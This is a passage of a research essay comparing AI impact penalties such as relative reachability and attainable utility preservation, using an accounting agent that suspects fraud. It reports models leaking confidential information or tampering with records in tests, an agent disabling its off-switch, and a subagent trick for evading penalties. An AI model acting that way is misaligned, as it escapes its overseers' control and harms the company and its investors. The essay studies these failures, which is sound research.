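A flood warning to the factory's owners or a report to the regulator matters because of what the recipient does next. Neither formula captures this directly, because both measure only what the agent itself could still do. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) note that both quantify what an action rules out "from the agent's perspective" rather than what people can do.

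### One message, two scores

If the agent tells the regulator and the company leaves it running, the scores are still 0.5 under relative reachability and 0.25 under AUP with the four goals. If the company finds out and switches the agent off at once, the agent can't change any of the four facts. Under relative reachability, it can reach only the state it is already in and has lost the other 15. Under AUP, it has lost three of its four goals, because it can no longer file the report, tell the manager or keep the regulator uninformed. The fourth goal is still met because nobody has touched the ledgers.

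| After the agent tells the regulator | Relative reachability | AUP | AUP's four goals, counted for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company leaves the agent running | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The company switches the agent off | 15/16, or 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent sent the same message in both rows. The last column doesn't change because the manager can still file the report, keep the ledgers and investigate the suspicion, whether or not the agent is running. The manager has lost only the ability to keep the regulator uninformed.

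An agent that is about to be switched off couldn't retract a mistaken report, which is some reason to give it a higher score, but the company could retract the report or switch the agent back on. The higher score also distorts the ranking, as it did for raising a concern, because even a small risk of shutdown makes informing the regulator score higher than secretly deleting the ledgers. A company that is committing fraud is probably more likely to retaliate than an honest one, so reporting will tend to look most drastic where it is most justified. An untraceable tip keeps the lower score, which gives the agent a reason to hide what it has done.

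### Effects that pass through another actor

The regulator's response may not affect the score. AUP gives 0.25 whether the regulator closes the matter within a day or suspends the company's licence and puts everyone out of work, as long as the agent keeps running and the four goals stay as attainable as before. A developer could add the goal "the licence is in force", and a suspension would then affect the score because the agent can't reverse it. But someone has to think of each such goal, and they probably wouldn't include an employee's ability to pay the rent.

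*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows that an agent could exploit this gap deliberately. In the main example, a robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized if it becomes better able to reach a red one. The short route passes close to the red button, so the robot has to take a long detour to avoid the penalty. Alternatively, it can build a second robot and send that along the short route. The second robot may come within one step of the red button, but there is no penalty because the first robot is still where it started and is no better able to reach that button.

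This works only if the second robot doesn't take orders from the first. If the first could shout "go south" and the second would obey, the first robot's ability would have grown and the penalty would apply. Armstrong's general point is that an agent can lower a penalty based on its future abilities by restricting those abilities, even without a second robot. A robot that had locked its own steering could walk straight past the red button without incurring the penalty, because it could no longer turn towards the button.

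The trick hides gains in power better than losses. Armstrong concludes that it undermines AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, much more than relative reachability, which is meant to preserve its options. That conclusion depends on using inaction from the start as the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the first robot can do nothing once the second is running, and every later step scores zero whatever the second robot does.

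One reader pointed out that inaction rollouts would catch much of this, since a prediction in which the first robot waits would show the second one acting freely. Armstrong corrected the post and accepted that the second robot can't be completely free if the comparison and the prediction both assume inaction. Another commenter thought the underlying fault was that the penalty doesn't distinguish subagents from people, and asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on details such as Carl's age, and the commenter doubted that a simple formula could be robust in a world where they matter. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that responsibility was a "red herring" in measuring impact.

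Turner's reply is reasonable for protecting objects in a simulated world but less convincing for ranking disclosures, because nearly all of a disclosure's effect depends on someone else's decision.

Informing a regulator resembles the subagent trick in that the agent brings in a more powerful actor, can't call it back, and receives a score that doesn't depend on what that actor does. But the agent didn't build the regulator or program it to get round a penalty. The regulator has legal authority to act, but it can check the evidence and decide not to. An agent that reports its suspicion is asking for an independent judgment, whereas Armstrong's robot uses a subagent to carry out its own plan.

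Counting the agent's impact only up to the regulator's decision may be fair for assigning blame, but it is a poor measure of how drastic a message is. Sending the ledgers to a criminal gang would then score no higher than sending them to the regulator, as long as each counted as one fact with one goal attached.

### Counting what other people can achieve

The obvious alternative is to measure other people's abilities. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define negative side effects by what they do to the agency of others in the same environment. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent finishes its task, other people then act, and the agent receives an extra reward that depends on how well those people can expect to do:

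extra reward = γ × the sum, over all people i, of αᵢ × E[Vᵢ(final state)]

Vᵢ is the total reward person i can expect from that state onwards, and E averages over the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants. The weight αᵢ, called the caring coefficient, sets how much person i matters. The losses-only version uses each person's value in the final state or the starting state, whichever is lower, so the agent gains nothing by making people better off than they were at the start.

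They compared this with a version based on the agent's own abilities, in a simulated kitchen where one agent cooks and another uses the kitchen afterwards. In the salad scenario, the two agents had the same abilities. A cooking agent with no extra reward left the fridge open and ruined the remaining ingredients, but both versions of the score prevented this. In two other scenarios, the next agent had different abilities, and only the version that took these into account avoided causing it trouble. This is direct evidence that it matters whose abilities are measured, though the researchers designed the scenarios to show the difference, and the cooking agent knew what the next one wanted.

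In an earlier version of the paper, Alamdari and colleagues (2021) also tested how much weight an agent must give to others, using a setting where two agents needed the same key to get into a factory.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
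| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the second agent go first |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to favor returning it. The exact weight hardly matters when the sacrifice is this small, but it matters a great deal when one person's gain is another's loss.

In another of their examples with this structure, Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks through her garden, which lies on the shortest path to the exit. With a weight of 1 on Alice, the agent walks round the garden. With a weight of 10, her 20 points count as 200, so the agent also spends 50 points on a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too. The formula doesn't indicate which weight is right. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales and that suitable weights may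 be hard to find.

### When true information does harm

When an agent informs people, what they already know also matters. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the method to changes in knowledge and belief. Its value V depends on both the state and what the person has observed, because people act on what they have seen.

They tested this in a kitchen where the person couldn't see into closed cupboards. In one experiment, the floor was wet and the robot's shortest path would have knocked over the warning sign. The robot took a detour with a 2-point penalty, which saved the person from a fall with a 10-point penalty. In another, a cupboard contained expired food. If the robot left the door open, the person would correctly learn that there was food inside but wouldn't see that it had expired, and would lose 8 points by fetching it and getting sick. The robot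 closed the door. A version that assumed the person could see everything left the door open and knocked over the sign.

The accounting case has a close parallel to the open cupboard. Suppose the agent sends the regulator a record of a suspicious payment without the invoice that explains it. Everything in the message is true, but the regulator may open an inquiry that the invoice would have prevented. A count of the agent's own abilities would give this message the same score as one with both documents, but a measure based on what happens to the company would give it a higher score.

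The method could also discourage honesty, because it penalises a false belief only if the belief makes somebody worse off, which Klassen and colleagues consider a limitation. They hand-coded the person's behaviour for these experiments. They also leave open what to do when many people have conflicting objectives. A report to a regulator usually involves such a conflict.

### The manager, the investor and the regulator

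The score can depend heavily on the weights, as a small example shows. Suppose the manager is responsible for the fraud and will file the false report if the agent does nothing. Three parties have one goal each: the manager wants to avoid an inquiry, an investor wants to see the true figures before buying shares, and the regulator wants to be able to check the accounts if it decides to. The table shows whether each can still achieve their goal.

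| What the agent does | Manager avoids an inquiry | Investor sees the true figures | Regulator can check the accounts | Losses only | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inform the regulator | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Delete the ledgers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Shutting down the agent no longer affects any of these scores, which is an improvement. But with equal weights, the losses-only version still gives informing the regulator the same score as destroying the evidence, because each takes one ability from one party.

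Giving less weight to the manager's wish to avoid an inquiry would break the tie. This would be justified if the manager were guilty, but the agent only suspects that. If the agent is 70% sure and gives a guilty manager's loss no weight, it weights the manager's loss at 0.3, and informing the regulator scores 0.1. The score would fall as the evidence got stronger, as it should, but it would also fall if the agent became more confident without better evidence. An agent that was wrongly certain of the fraud could therefore report it without asking anyone.

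The choice of whom to include can matter even more. Suppose an inquiry would lead to 200 employees losing their jobs, and each employee's ability to keep working there counts as much as any other goal. Informing the regulator then takes an ability from 201 of 203 parties and scores 0.99, while deleting the ledgers scores 0.005. Leaving the employees out would be hard to defend, but including them makes reporting a large employer score worse than destroying its records.

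Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest borrowing from theories of fairness. An agent could look only at whoever would end up worst off, or it could give more weight to people with lower expected returns. Neither rule depends on how people came to be badly off. A manager facing prison might well be the worst-off person in the case, and an agent following the first rule would then protect the manager from exposure.

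Counting only the abilities of the people an agent works for isn't safe either. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in small gridworlds that also contained a bystander. They measured how much each person's actions influenced what happened over the next three steps. The bystander had less influence than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. The highest figure came from assistants that tried to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place.

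When Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's influence, the bystander's influence rose in 52% of the 106 layouts where helping the user alone had reduced it. It didn't change significantly in the rest, and the user earned noticeably less reward. The researchers weighted both people equally but concede that there is no "ground truth as to who to prioritize". For an accounting agent, the manager is the user and the investor is a bystander, so measuring only the manager's abilities would give the agent a strong reason to keep quiet.

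### Measuring human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build the weighing of people into the formula. They count how many different goals a person could achieve, without trying to find out which of them the person actually has. In the 2026 version, the first step is:

power of person h = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals g, of C(h, g)^ζ

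C(h, g) is the probability that the person achieves the goal, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that two certain options count for more than two coin tosses. Someone who can choose among k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so two options give 1 bit and eight give 3. The second step combines people:

total power = −log₂ of the sum, over all people h, of 2^(−ξ × power of h)

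The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. With ξ = 1, the 2025 choice, a person with k certain options adds 1/k to the sum, which the agent tries to keep small. Taking one option from a person who has two raises the sum by 0.5. Giving more options to one other person who already has two can't offset this, because that person's 0.5 can shrink but never reach zero. Giving more options to two such people can offset it if each ends up with at least five.

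Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that an agent can learn to be useful by increasing someone's options. But the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment doesn't test how the formula weighs people against each other.

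The accounting case does need that weighing. Suppose the manager has ten options and the investor, who knows only the false figures, has one. Informing the regulator gives the investor a second option, which lowers the sum by 0.5. If the manager loses only the option of hiding the fraud, the sum rises by 1/9 − 1/10, or about 0.01, so informing the regulator is clearly an improvement. That seems right, and the formula gives this result without anyone having to judge the manager's guilt.

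If the manager goes to prison and has only one option left, the sum rises by 0.9. One investor's gain no longer offsets this, but two investors' gains do, so the result depends on the number of victims. The manager's guilt has no effect, because Heitzig and Potham require the total to depend only on how much power people have and not on who they are. The sum would also rise by 0.9 if a mistaken inquiry ruined an innocent manager. This anonymity is a sensible safeguard against an agent that favours some people, but it also rules out treating a fraudster's loss differently from anyone else's.

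Some of the behaviour expected of this agent would also be awkward if its job included reporting wrongdoing. Heitzig and Potham expect that it would usually disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. They also expect that it might mislead people about how others will behave, if the truth would make those people less able to achieve their goals. They suggest an extra penalty to discourage this. Without one, an agent that expected an honest report to start a damaging panic among investors could increase its measure of human power by misleading them.

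## How the choice of states and goals changes the ranking

A developer who has decided whose abilities count still has to list the facts that make up a state, or the goals used to measure attainable utility. Two reasonable lists can lead to opposite rankings of the same acts.

### Splitting one fact into two

Suppose the accounting agent can either send its suspicion to the regulator and the press together or erase all the ledgers. If the description has one fact for "outsiders told" and one for "ledgers deleted", each act changes one fact, and relative reachability scores both 0.5. If an engineer lists the regulator and the press as separate facts, the message scores 0.75 and the deletion still scores 0.5. If another engineer keeps outsiders as one fact but lists the two ledger files separately, the deletion scores 0.75 and the message scores 0.5.

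| Description | Telling both outsiders | Deleting all ledgers |
|---|---|---|
| One fact for outsiders, one for ledgers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regulator and press separate, one fact for ledgers | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One fact for outsiders, two ledger files | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Regulator and press separate, twelve monthly ledgers | 0.75 | 0.9998 |

The agent does the same two things in every row, and neither engineer has made a mistake. Merging facts isn't a safe default, because it hides differences that matter. If a single fact covers both telling the regulator and telling the press, an agent that has already told the regulator can then tell the press and score 0 for it.

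One possible rule is to split a fact only where the agent can change the parts separately. If the agent can only delete both ledger files together, it can never reach a state in which only one is missing. Listing such states would lower every score by the same factor, which wouldn't change the ranking. But an agent that can edit files can usually delete a single line, so under this rule a ledger with 10,000 lines counts as 10,000 facts, and so does a mailing list with 10,000 addresses.

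### Adding one goal

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) with the four goals used earlier doesn't have this problem, because deleting the ledgers counts only once, against the goal "ledgers intact", however many files the ledgers fill. AUP's ranking depends instead on the list of goals, and adding one goal can change it.

| Auxiliary goals | Tell the manager | File | Inform the regulator | Delete the ledgers |
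|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plus "the share price is undisturbed" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Plus "last year's accounts can be audited" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Plus "no false report is on file" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the table's assumptions, only informing the regulator disturbs the share price, and only the deletion prevents an audit of last year's accounts. A company could plausibly want a stable share price or the ability to audit those accounts. If the developer adds both goals, the two acts tie again at 0.33.

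In the last row, filing a suspect report no longer scores 0. The score of 0.2 assumes that the report is certainly false. If the agent is 70% sure that it is false, filing lowers the attainable value of the new goal from 1 to 0.3 and scores 0.14, so the score rises with the strength of the suspicion, as it should.

The repair also lowers the scores for informing the regulator and deleting the ledgers from 0.25 to 0.2. Neither act has changed, but the formula now divides by five goals instead of four. An agent that has to ask before any act scoring above 0.2 would no longer have to ask before either one. Each further goal unrelated to these acts lowers their scores again, so a developer who extends the list also has to reset the threshold.

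### Counting options

Economists had a similar difficulty measuring how much freedom of choice a set of options gives. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that the only way to rank sets that satisfies three plausible axioms is by the number of options they contain.

The first axiom is that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since none of them offers a choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more freedom.

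Together, the axioms rank sets of options by size. For example, the first axiom implies that having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a red bus. The third implies that adding a blue bus to both sets keeps them equal, so a train and a blue bus offer as much freedom as a red bus and a blue bus. Repeating this step makes all sets of the same size equal, and the second and third axioms together put larger sets above smaller ones.

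The example also shows that counting options ignores how much they differ. Two buses that differ only in colour hardly give a traveller a choice, yet they count for as much as a train and a bus, which give a real one. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting principle "naive".

Relative reachability has the same mathematical form when there is no discounting or chance and an act only removes options. The score is then the number of states the agent can no longer reach, divided by the total number of states. Pattanaik and Xu were writing about people's freedom, not side effects, but the objection about the buses applies to both measures. A state missing only March's ledger and a state missing only April's are about as similar as the red bus and the blue bus, yet relative reachability counts them as two.

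Avoiding this means giving up at least one axiom. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, compared the counting rule with alternatives, including one based on the range that the options cover. A second bus adds almost nothing to the range because it is so close to the first. But to use such a rule in the accounting case, somebody would have to decide how far apart any two states are, which is close to the question the score was supposed to answer. For instance, they would have to decide whether a leak to the press is further from silence than a missing ledger is.

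### Options for future tastes

AUP resembles a different result, from Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), which studies people who choose a set of options now and pick one from it later. They consider a set at least as good as any part of it, and they may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. For example, someone booking a restaurant for next month might prefer one that serves both fish and meat because they don't know yet which they will want.

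Kreps also needed a condition about useless additions: if an option adds nothing to a set, it adds nothing to that set after the set has grown. For a finite number of options, such a person behaves as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes and valued a set like this:

value of set A = the sum, over all possible future tastes t, of the maximum, over options x in A, of U(x, t)

U(x, t) is how good option x is for someone with taste t. If we replace the tastes with auxiliary goals and the set of options with the outcomes the agent can still bring about, each maximum is an attainable utility. When an act only closes off options, its averaged AUP score is the drop in the sum of these maxima, divided by the number of goals. This similarity is also only formal, and it fails when an act opens up options, because Kreps's diner would welcome them but the two-sided version of AUP penalises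 them.

The sum handles the bus example well, because having a blue bus as well as a red one increases the sum only if some future taste prefers blue. Similarly, AUP with the four goals ignores how many files the ledgers fill.

However, this model doesn't determine the weights. If a taste has a probability of 30%, multiplying its utilities by three and dividing its probability by three leaves its contribution to the sum unchanged. So we can't tell from a person's choices among sets whether they think a taste is likely or just care about it a great deal. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that existing models of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs, and proposes also observing how people's choices change when they receive outside information.

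The list of tastes isn't unique in Kreps's model either. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) obtained uniqueness results that Kreps's model couldn't, but only by letting people choose from a richer collection of sets.

Both gaps matter to a developer who wants to derive the goals from people's preferences. To weight the goal of holding the report back, the developer needs to know both how likely the company is to want that, say 30%, and how much it matters compared with other goals, such as the share price. A developer who scores every goal from 0 to 1 and averages the results is assuming that all of them matter equally.

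Agreement on the ranking also wouldn't show which goals were used. The original four goals put the five options in the same order as the six goals that include both the share price and last year's accounts, but the two sets can give other acts different scores. For example, a press release that disturbs only the share price scores 0 with the four goals and 0.17 with the six.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

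Turner and colleagues proved a limited invariance result for AUP. If a designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by the same positive number c and adds the same number b to each, the penalty is multiplied by c. If the score divides this penalty by the penalty of some mild action, that second penalty is also multiplied by c, so the score doesn't change.

The more common scale is the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing for one step. With this scale, adding a constant to all the goals changes the scores, though multiplying them by a constant still doesn't. Adding 1 to each of the four end-judged goals raises the scale from 4 to 8, so the score for informing the regulator falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The acts keep the same order because they share a divisor, but a fixed threshold would again need resetting.

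The result covers only changes that apply equally to all the goals. Suppose the designer triples the reward for intact ledgers and leaves the other three goals alone. The deletion then scores 3/6, or 0.5, and informing the regulator scores 1/6, or 0.17, although the two acts tied before. Tripling the reward wouldn't change the behavior of an agent pursuing only intact ledgers, but it changes these scores because the formula adds the goals together.

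A designer can rule this out by requiring every goal to be measured on a scale from 0 at worst to 1 at best. The goals in the accounting case already use this scale, but the choice of a fifth goal still decided whether informing the regulator or deleting the ledgers scored higher. The proof does not show that the ranking stays the same when a designer adds a goal, drops one, or splits one into two.

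### Coarser descriptions

As a remedy, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world only in broad terms, using millions or even billions of varied quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of these quantities form a group and count as the same. The penalty is the largest change in any group's probability from switching on the AI.

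The designers need enough quantities that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them. The quantities needn't be precise or mean much to anyone, but the designers have to leave out anything tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption. The consumption of the whole county could stay in.

This penalty isn't sensitive to splitting, because it takes the largest difference, not the sum of the differences. But it can't rank objections. With the four facts as the quantities, any act that is certain to change at least one of them moves all the probability from one group of worlds to another and scores 1, so raising a concern and deleting the ledgers tie at the maximum. With Armstrong and Levinstein's global quantities, both acts would probably score close to 0. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention softer versions of the penalty, which might give the two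 acts different scores, but a version that added up differences could become sensitive to splitting again.

Krakovna instead said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference people care about. It should distinguish green vases from red ones if someone prefers green, but it can ignore the exact positions of the molecules in a vase. Krakovna hoped that an agent trained on tasks set by people would learn suitable features by itself, but hadn't tried to build this.

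The rule removes molecules from the description of the office but doesn't settle how many facts the description should contain. People care whether the press knows in addition to the regulator, so these have to be separate facts. An auditor checking March also cares whether March's ledger is the missing one, so the ledgers need twelve facts, and deleting them scores 0.9998. Krakovna thought such features might make it unnecessary to weight some goals more than others, but wasn't sure. This example still needs the weights, because without them the deletion's score depends on the number of months in a year.

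A test that separates natural facts from contrived ones would help. An engineer could define a single fact as "the regulator has been told or March's ledger is gone", which would be useless for ranking the two acts. Armstrong and Levinstein met the same problem while trying to get an AI to extend the idea of low impact to new situations. They describe a category that means "nothing happens" if a second AI is off and "a nuclear war starts" if it is on. Such a category looks artificial, but they know of no easy way to rule it out.

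### Learned weights and random goals

Another remedy is to keep the fine description and weight each state using people's feedback. The weights can undo the effect of a split: if the states in which both the regulator and the press know carry half of the total weight, telling both scores 0.5 again, as it did when the description treated their knowing as one fact.

The drawback is the number of judgments people must make. A description with 15 yes-or-no facts has 32,768 states, and nobody can say how much they value being able to reach each one. Asking for one number per fact is more practical. Suppose people put 0.8 of the weight on states in which the ledgers are intact and 0.6 on states in which the regulator hasn't been told, and the developer multiplies such numbers to get the weight of each state. Deleting the ledgers then scores 0.8 and informing the regulator scores 0.6, the same numbers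 that people supplied. The formula adds information only when the agent does both, which scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.92.

Attainable utility still depends on how the states are described when the goals are random, even though random goals seem to avoid the need for judgment. Five random goals were enough in Turner and colleagues' test worlds. Suppose each goal assigns every final state an independent random value between 0 and 1. The best of n such values is n/(n + 1) on average, so the attainable utility depends on how many states the agent can still reach. In the original accounting case, any one of the four acts cuts this number from 16 to 8, which lowers the average attainable utility from 0.94 to 0.89.

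With any one sample of goals, one act will score worse than another by luck. Two samples of five random goals would disagree about half the time on whether informing the regulator or deleting the ledgers is worse. Larger samples bring the two acts' scores closer together but don't settle their order. AUP with random goals therefore fails the requirement that two samples drawn by the same method give the same ranking.

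If the engineer splits outsiders into regulator and press, there are 32 states. Deleting the ledgers leaves 16 reachable and lowers the average attainable utility by about 0.03, while telling both outsiders leaves 8 reachable and lowers it by about 0.08. A large sample of goals would now rank the two acts reliably, but it would give the larger penalty to whichever act involves more facts, as relative reachability does.

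Turner and colleagues expected that agents with a limited view of their surroundings would do better with a few goals related to their work. In their example, an agent learns to handle vases, then clean, then make widgets, and keeps all three as auxiliary goals when it gets a more ambitious task. An accounting agent might have learned to reconcile accounts, answer auditors' questions and pay invoices. If the first two tasks require the ledgers, deleting the ledgers scores 0.67, which seems about right. Informing the regulator scores 0, and so does sending the same material to the press, because the agent's training never included keeping a secret.

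### Whether a penalty can be neutral about values

Side-effect penalties were appealing partly because they might work without a theory of what people want. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in online discussions of Turner's proposal in 2018. Shah argues that a penalty should be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still let the agent do useful things, but thinks it is very hard to meet all three requirements at once.

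It is easy to design a penalty that makes no reference to human values and prevents every catastrophe the agent could cause by acting, if the agent doesn't have to be useful. If the task is worth at most 1 and every action except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2, the agent will never act. To show that safety depends on values, Shah imagined a world in which people cared intensely about never losing to a machine at the board game Go. Building a program that wins at Go would be a catastrophe there, although it would change very little physically.

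Turner replied that nobody had yet described a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, or a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in some low-impact way. Turner also warned that it is hard to tell "this can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it", and thought that believing the first had already held the field back. Shah agreed that the claim was too strong and demanded instead that any new proposal explain why the argument doesn't apply to it. Shah also suggested, as a weak claim, that AUP couldn't safely design a robot to care for elderly people.

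Shah and Turner also disagreed about the off-switch. Because people tend to switch off agents that do things they hate, AUP takes some account of their values without anyone programming them in. Shah liked this but pointed out that the more a penalty relies on this effect, the less neutral the penalty is. Turner answered that AUP still doesn't require the agent to learn values. He later suggested, with low confidence, that a designer might have to choose two out of three: large effects, no fixed description of the world, and few assumptions about values.

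Krakovna largely agreed with Shah, saying on AXRP that a penalty probably won't be both value-neutral and useful. Krakovna recalled Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the loss matters if it was special in some way, and only information about people's preferences can distinguish the two cases. Krakovna had reservations about the example but not about the general point.

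Turner's reply is somewhat persuasive for catastrophes. An agent that seizes control of a company's computers changes what it could achieve for almost any goal, so with most lists of goals, the score will reflect this. But in the accounting case, each of the four acts permanently changes one fact, so any score that treats the facts alike must rate the acts equally. As with relative reachability, no threshold can then be both useful and safe. In this small case, the conflict Shah suspected follows from the symmetry of the four facts.

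If the score has to contain human judgments anyway, a developer could train a model to predict directly how drastic people would find each act. Krakovna recognised that learning preferences for a penalty may be no easier than learning them in general, but thought a separate term for low impact might be easier to interpret. That would help in an office, where a manager who objects that the agent contacts the regulator too readily could read a list of six goals with their weights and dispute how it treats the share price, which would be much harder to do with a single number from a neural network.

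## Where the scores agree and disagree with judgments of drasticness

A manager who disputes a list of goals needs a standard to compare with the scores it produces, and the obvious one is how drastic people find the same acts. People seldom put numbers on that, so the best evidence comes from whistleblowing rules and from how AI researchers classify what models do.

### How institutions grade a report

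Whether a report counts as whistleblowing depends largely on who receives it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), which argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, cites Jubb's definition of whistleblowing as a deliberate, non-obligatory disclosure of non-trivial wrongdoing to an outside body that could correct it. By this definition, telling the manager is not whistleblowing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the legal scholar Orly Lobel's view that internal reporting should come first, and that going outside is reasonable if the internal process doesn't respond.

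European Union law is less strict about the order. According to Ethical Mining's *The Risks of Whistleblowing*, employees are free to choose between internal and external channels, although companies presumably prefer to hear first. But WeMoral's *External whistleblower report*, a vendor's guide, says that people who go to the press keep their legal protection only if earlier reports failed to address the problem, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that an external report would lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. Britain has a similar test, which also requires that the person gain nothing and reasonably believe the information is substantially true.

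These rules clearly treat the press as a last resort, although legal protection isn't a measure of mildness. Protection also depends on circumstances. A letter to a newspaper could be unprotected in March but protected in June because the regulator did nothing in between.

Employers, too, seem to judge how drastic a report is by who receives it. In 33 cases where an employer wrongfully fired someone for reporting wrongdoing, people who had reported outside the organization suffered more extensive retaliation than people who had reported internally, although the outside reporters had stronger evidence.

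### How often AI models report to outsiders

*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gave 12 language models a job much like the accounting agent's. Each model had to summarise and log a company's confidential documents, and also had tools to send email and to export, change or delete files. Half of the 128 scenarios contained evidence of wrongdoing, and the rest had similar documents with nothing wrong in them. Each model went through every scenario five times.

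Together, the models contacted outsiders such as regulators or journalists in 13.0% of runs in the wrongdoing scenarios and 2.8% in the others. Eleven of the 12 models contacted people inside the company more often than outsiders. Gemma 3 12B contacted insiders in 51.7% of all runs and outsiders in 26.4%, while GPT-5-mini rarely contacted either. This fits the idea that going outside is the bigger step, but the evidence is weak, because a model may often take an action that it would not rate as mild, and because most of the models were small or old.

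The researchers counted a run as misaligned if the model emailed an outsider or deleted a report, but not if it only emailed the compliance office. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) with the original four goals makes the same distinction. It gives telling the regulator and deleting the ledgers a score of 0.25, and an internal report a score of 0.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. In one simulation, an assistant at an AI company finds an old test result suggesting that the company is about to publish a misleading safety claim. It can raise this with its superiors, but they review the evidence and tell it to drop the matter. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company without authorisation in 3 of 20 runs. Six other models did so in 1 of 20 runs each, and six never did. The researchers searched for scenarios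 that would produce failures and tuned them on particular models, so these numbers don't predict how often it would happen in real use.

Lynch and colleagues consider it reasonable for the assistant to press its concern internally, but they object to what it did in one run with Claude Opus 4.5. After finding its external channels blocked, the assistant gave a nervous employee evidence and wording for a post in a chat channel shared with safety researchers outside the company. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that Anthropic called the study's findings "clear misaligned behaviour", but remarked that Claude may have acted ethically in this scenario. People who disagree about whether the act was right could still agree that it was drastic, so a score for drasticness doesn't have to settle whether an act is justified.

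In tests with Anthropic's *Petri*, a tool in which one AI model audits another, whether a model reported a company's wrongdoing depended heavily on how much independence its instructions gave it and on whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic concludes that whistleblowing is not generally appropriate for current AI systems, partly because they often have limited or skewed information and misunderstand it.

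### Pairs on which the scores do well

Each pair below contains a mild act and a more drastic one. Relative reachability (RR) is in its usual form, which counts only losses, and is used without discounting. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) counts both gains and losses.

| Milder act | More drastic act | RR | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting ledgers that have a backup | Deleting the only copy | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.25 |
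| Pausing an account | Closing it for good | 0 and 0.67 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Leaving an off-switch alone | Disabling it | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.95 |

The first row repeats the results for the accounting case. In the second row, an account can be open, paused or closed. The agent can reopen a paused account, so pausing leaves all three states reachable, while closing the account leaves only one. The AUP score uses two goals, "open at the end" and "closed at the end", and closing the account makes "open at the end" impossible. Both formulas would still give a pause 0 if it delayed everyone's wages by a week, so they agree with judgments of drasticness only if the pause is short or harmless.

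The third row is Turner's off-switch example, where only a score that counts gains gives the right order.

Irreversibility also matters to the people who judge AI models. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder closing a company asks an agent to send investors a figure that conceals a $35,000 payment to the founder. Some models helped by altering company records. DeepSeek V4 did this in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In a few runs, an agent instead warned the victims from the founder's laptop. The researchers prefer refusal to either response. They object to the warning partly because it is irreversible and the agent might be wrong about the founder's guilt.

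If the tampering and the warning each permanently change one fact, relative reachability would score both at 0.5 and refusal at 0. These scores match the researchers' view fairly well, though refusal scores 0 only because it is the baseline.

### One message, four recipients

Suppose the accounting agent can send the same message to the manager, the compliance office, the regulator or the press. The case now has six facts (one for each recipient, one for the filing and one for the ledgers) and 64 states. AUP has a fifth goal, "the press has not been told". The scores depend on whether the recipients pass the message on.

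| Recipient | RR, message stays put | RR, message spreads | AUP, message stays put | AUP, message spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
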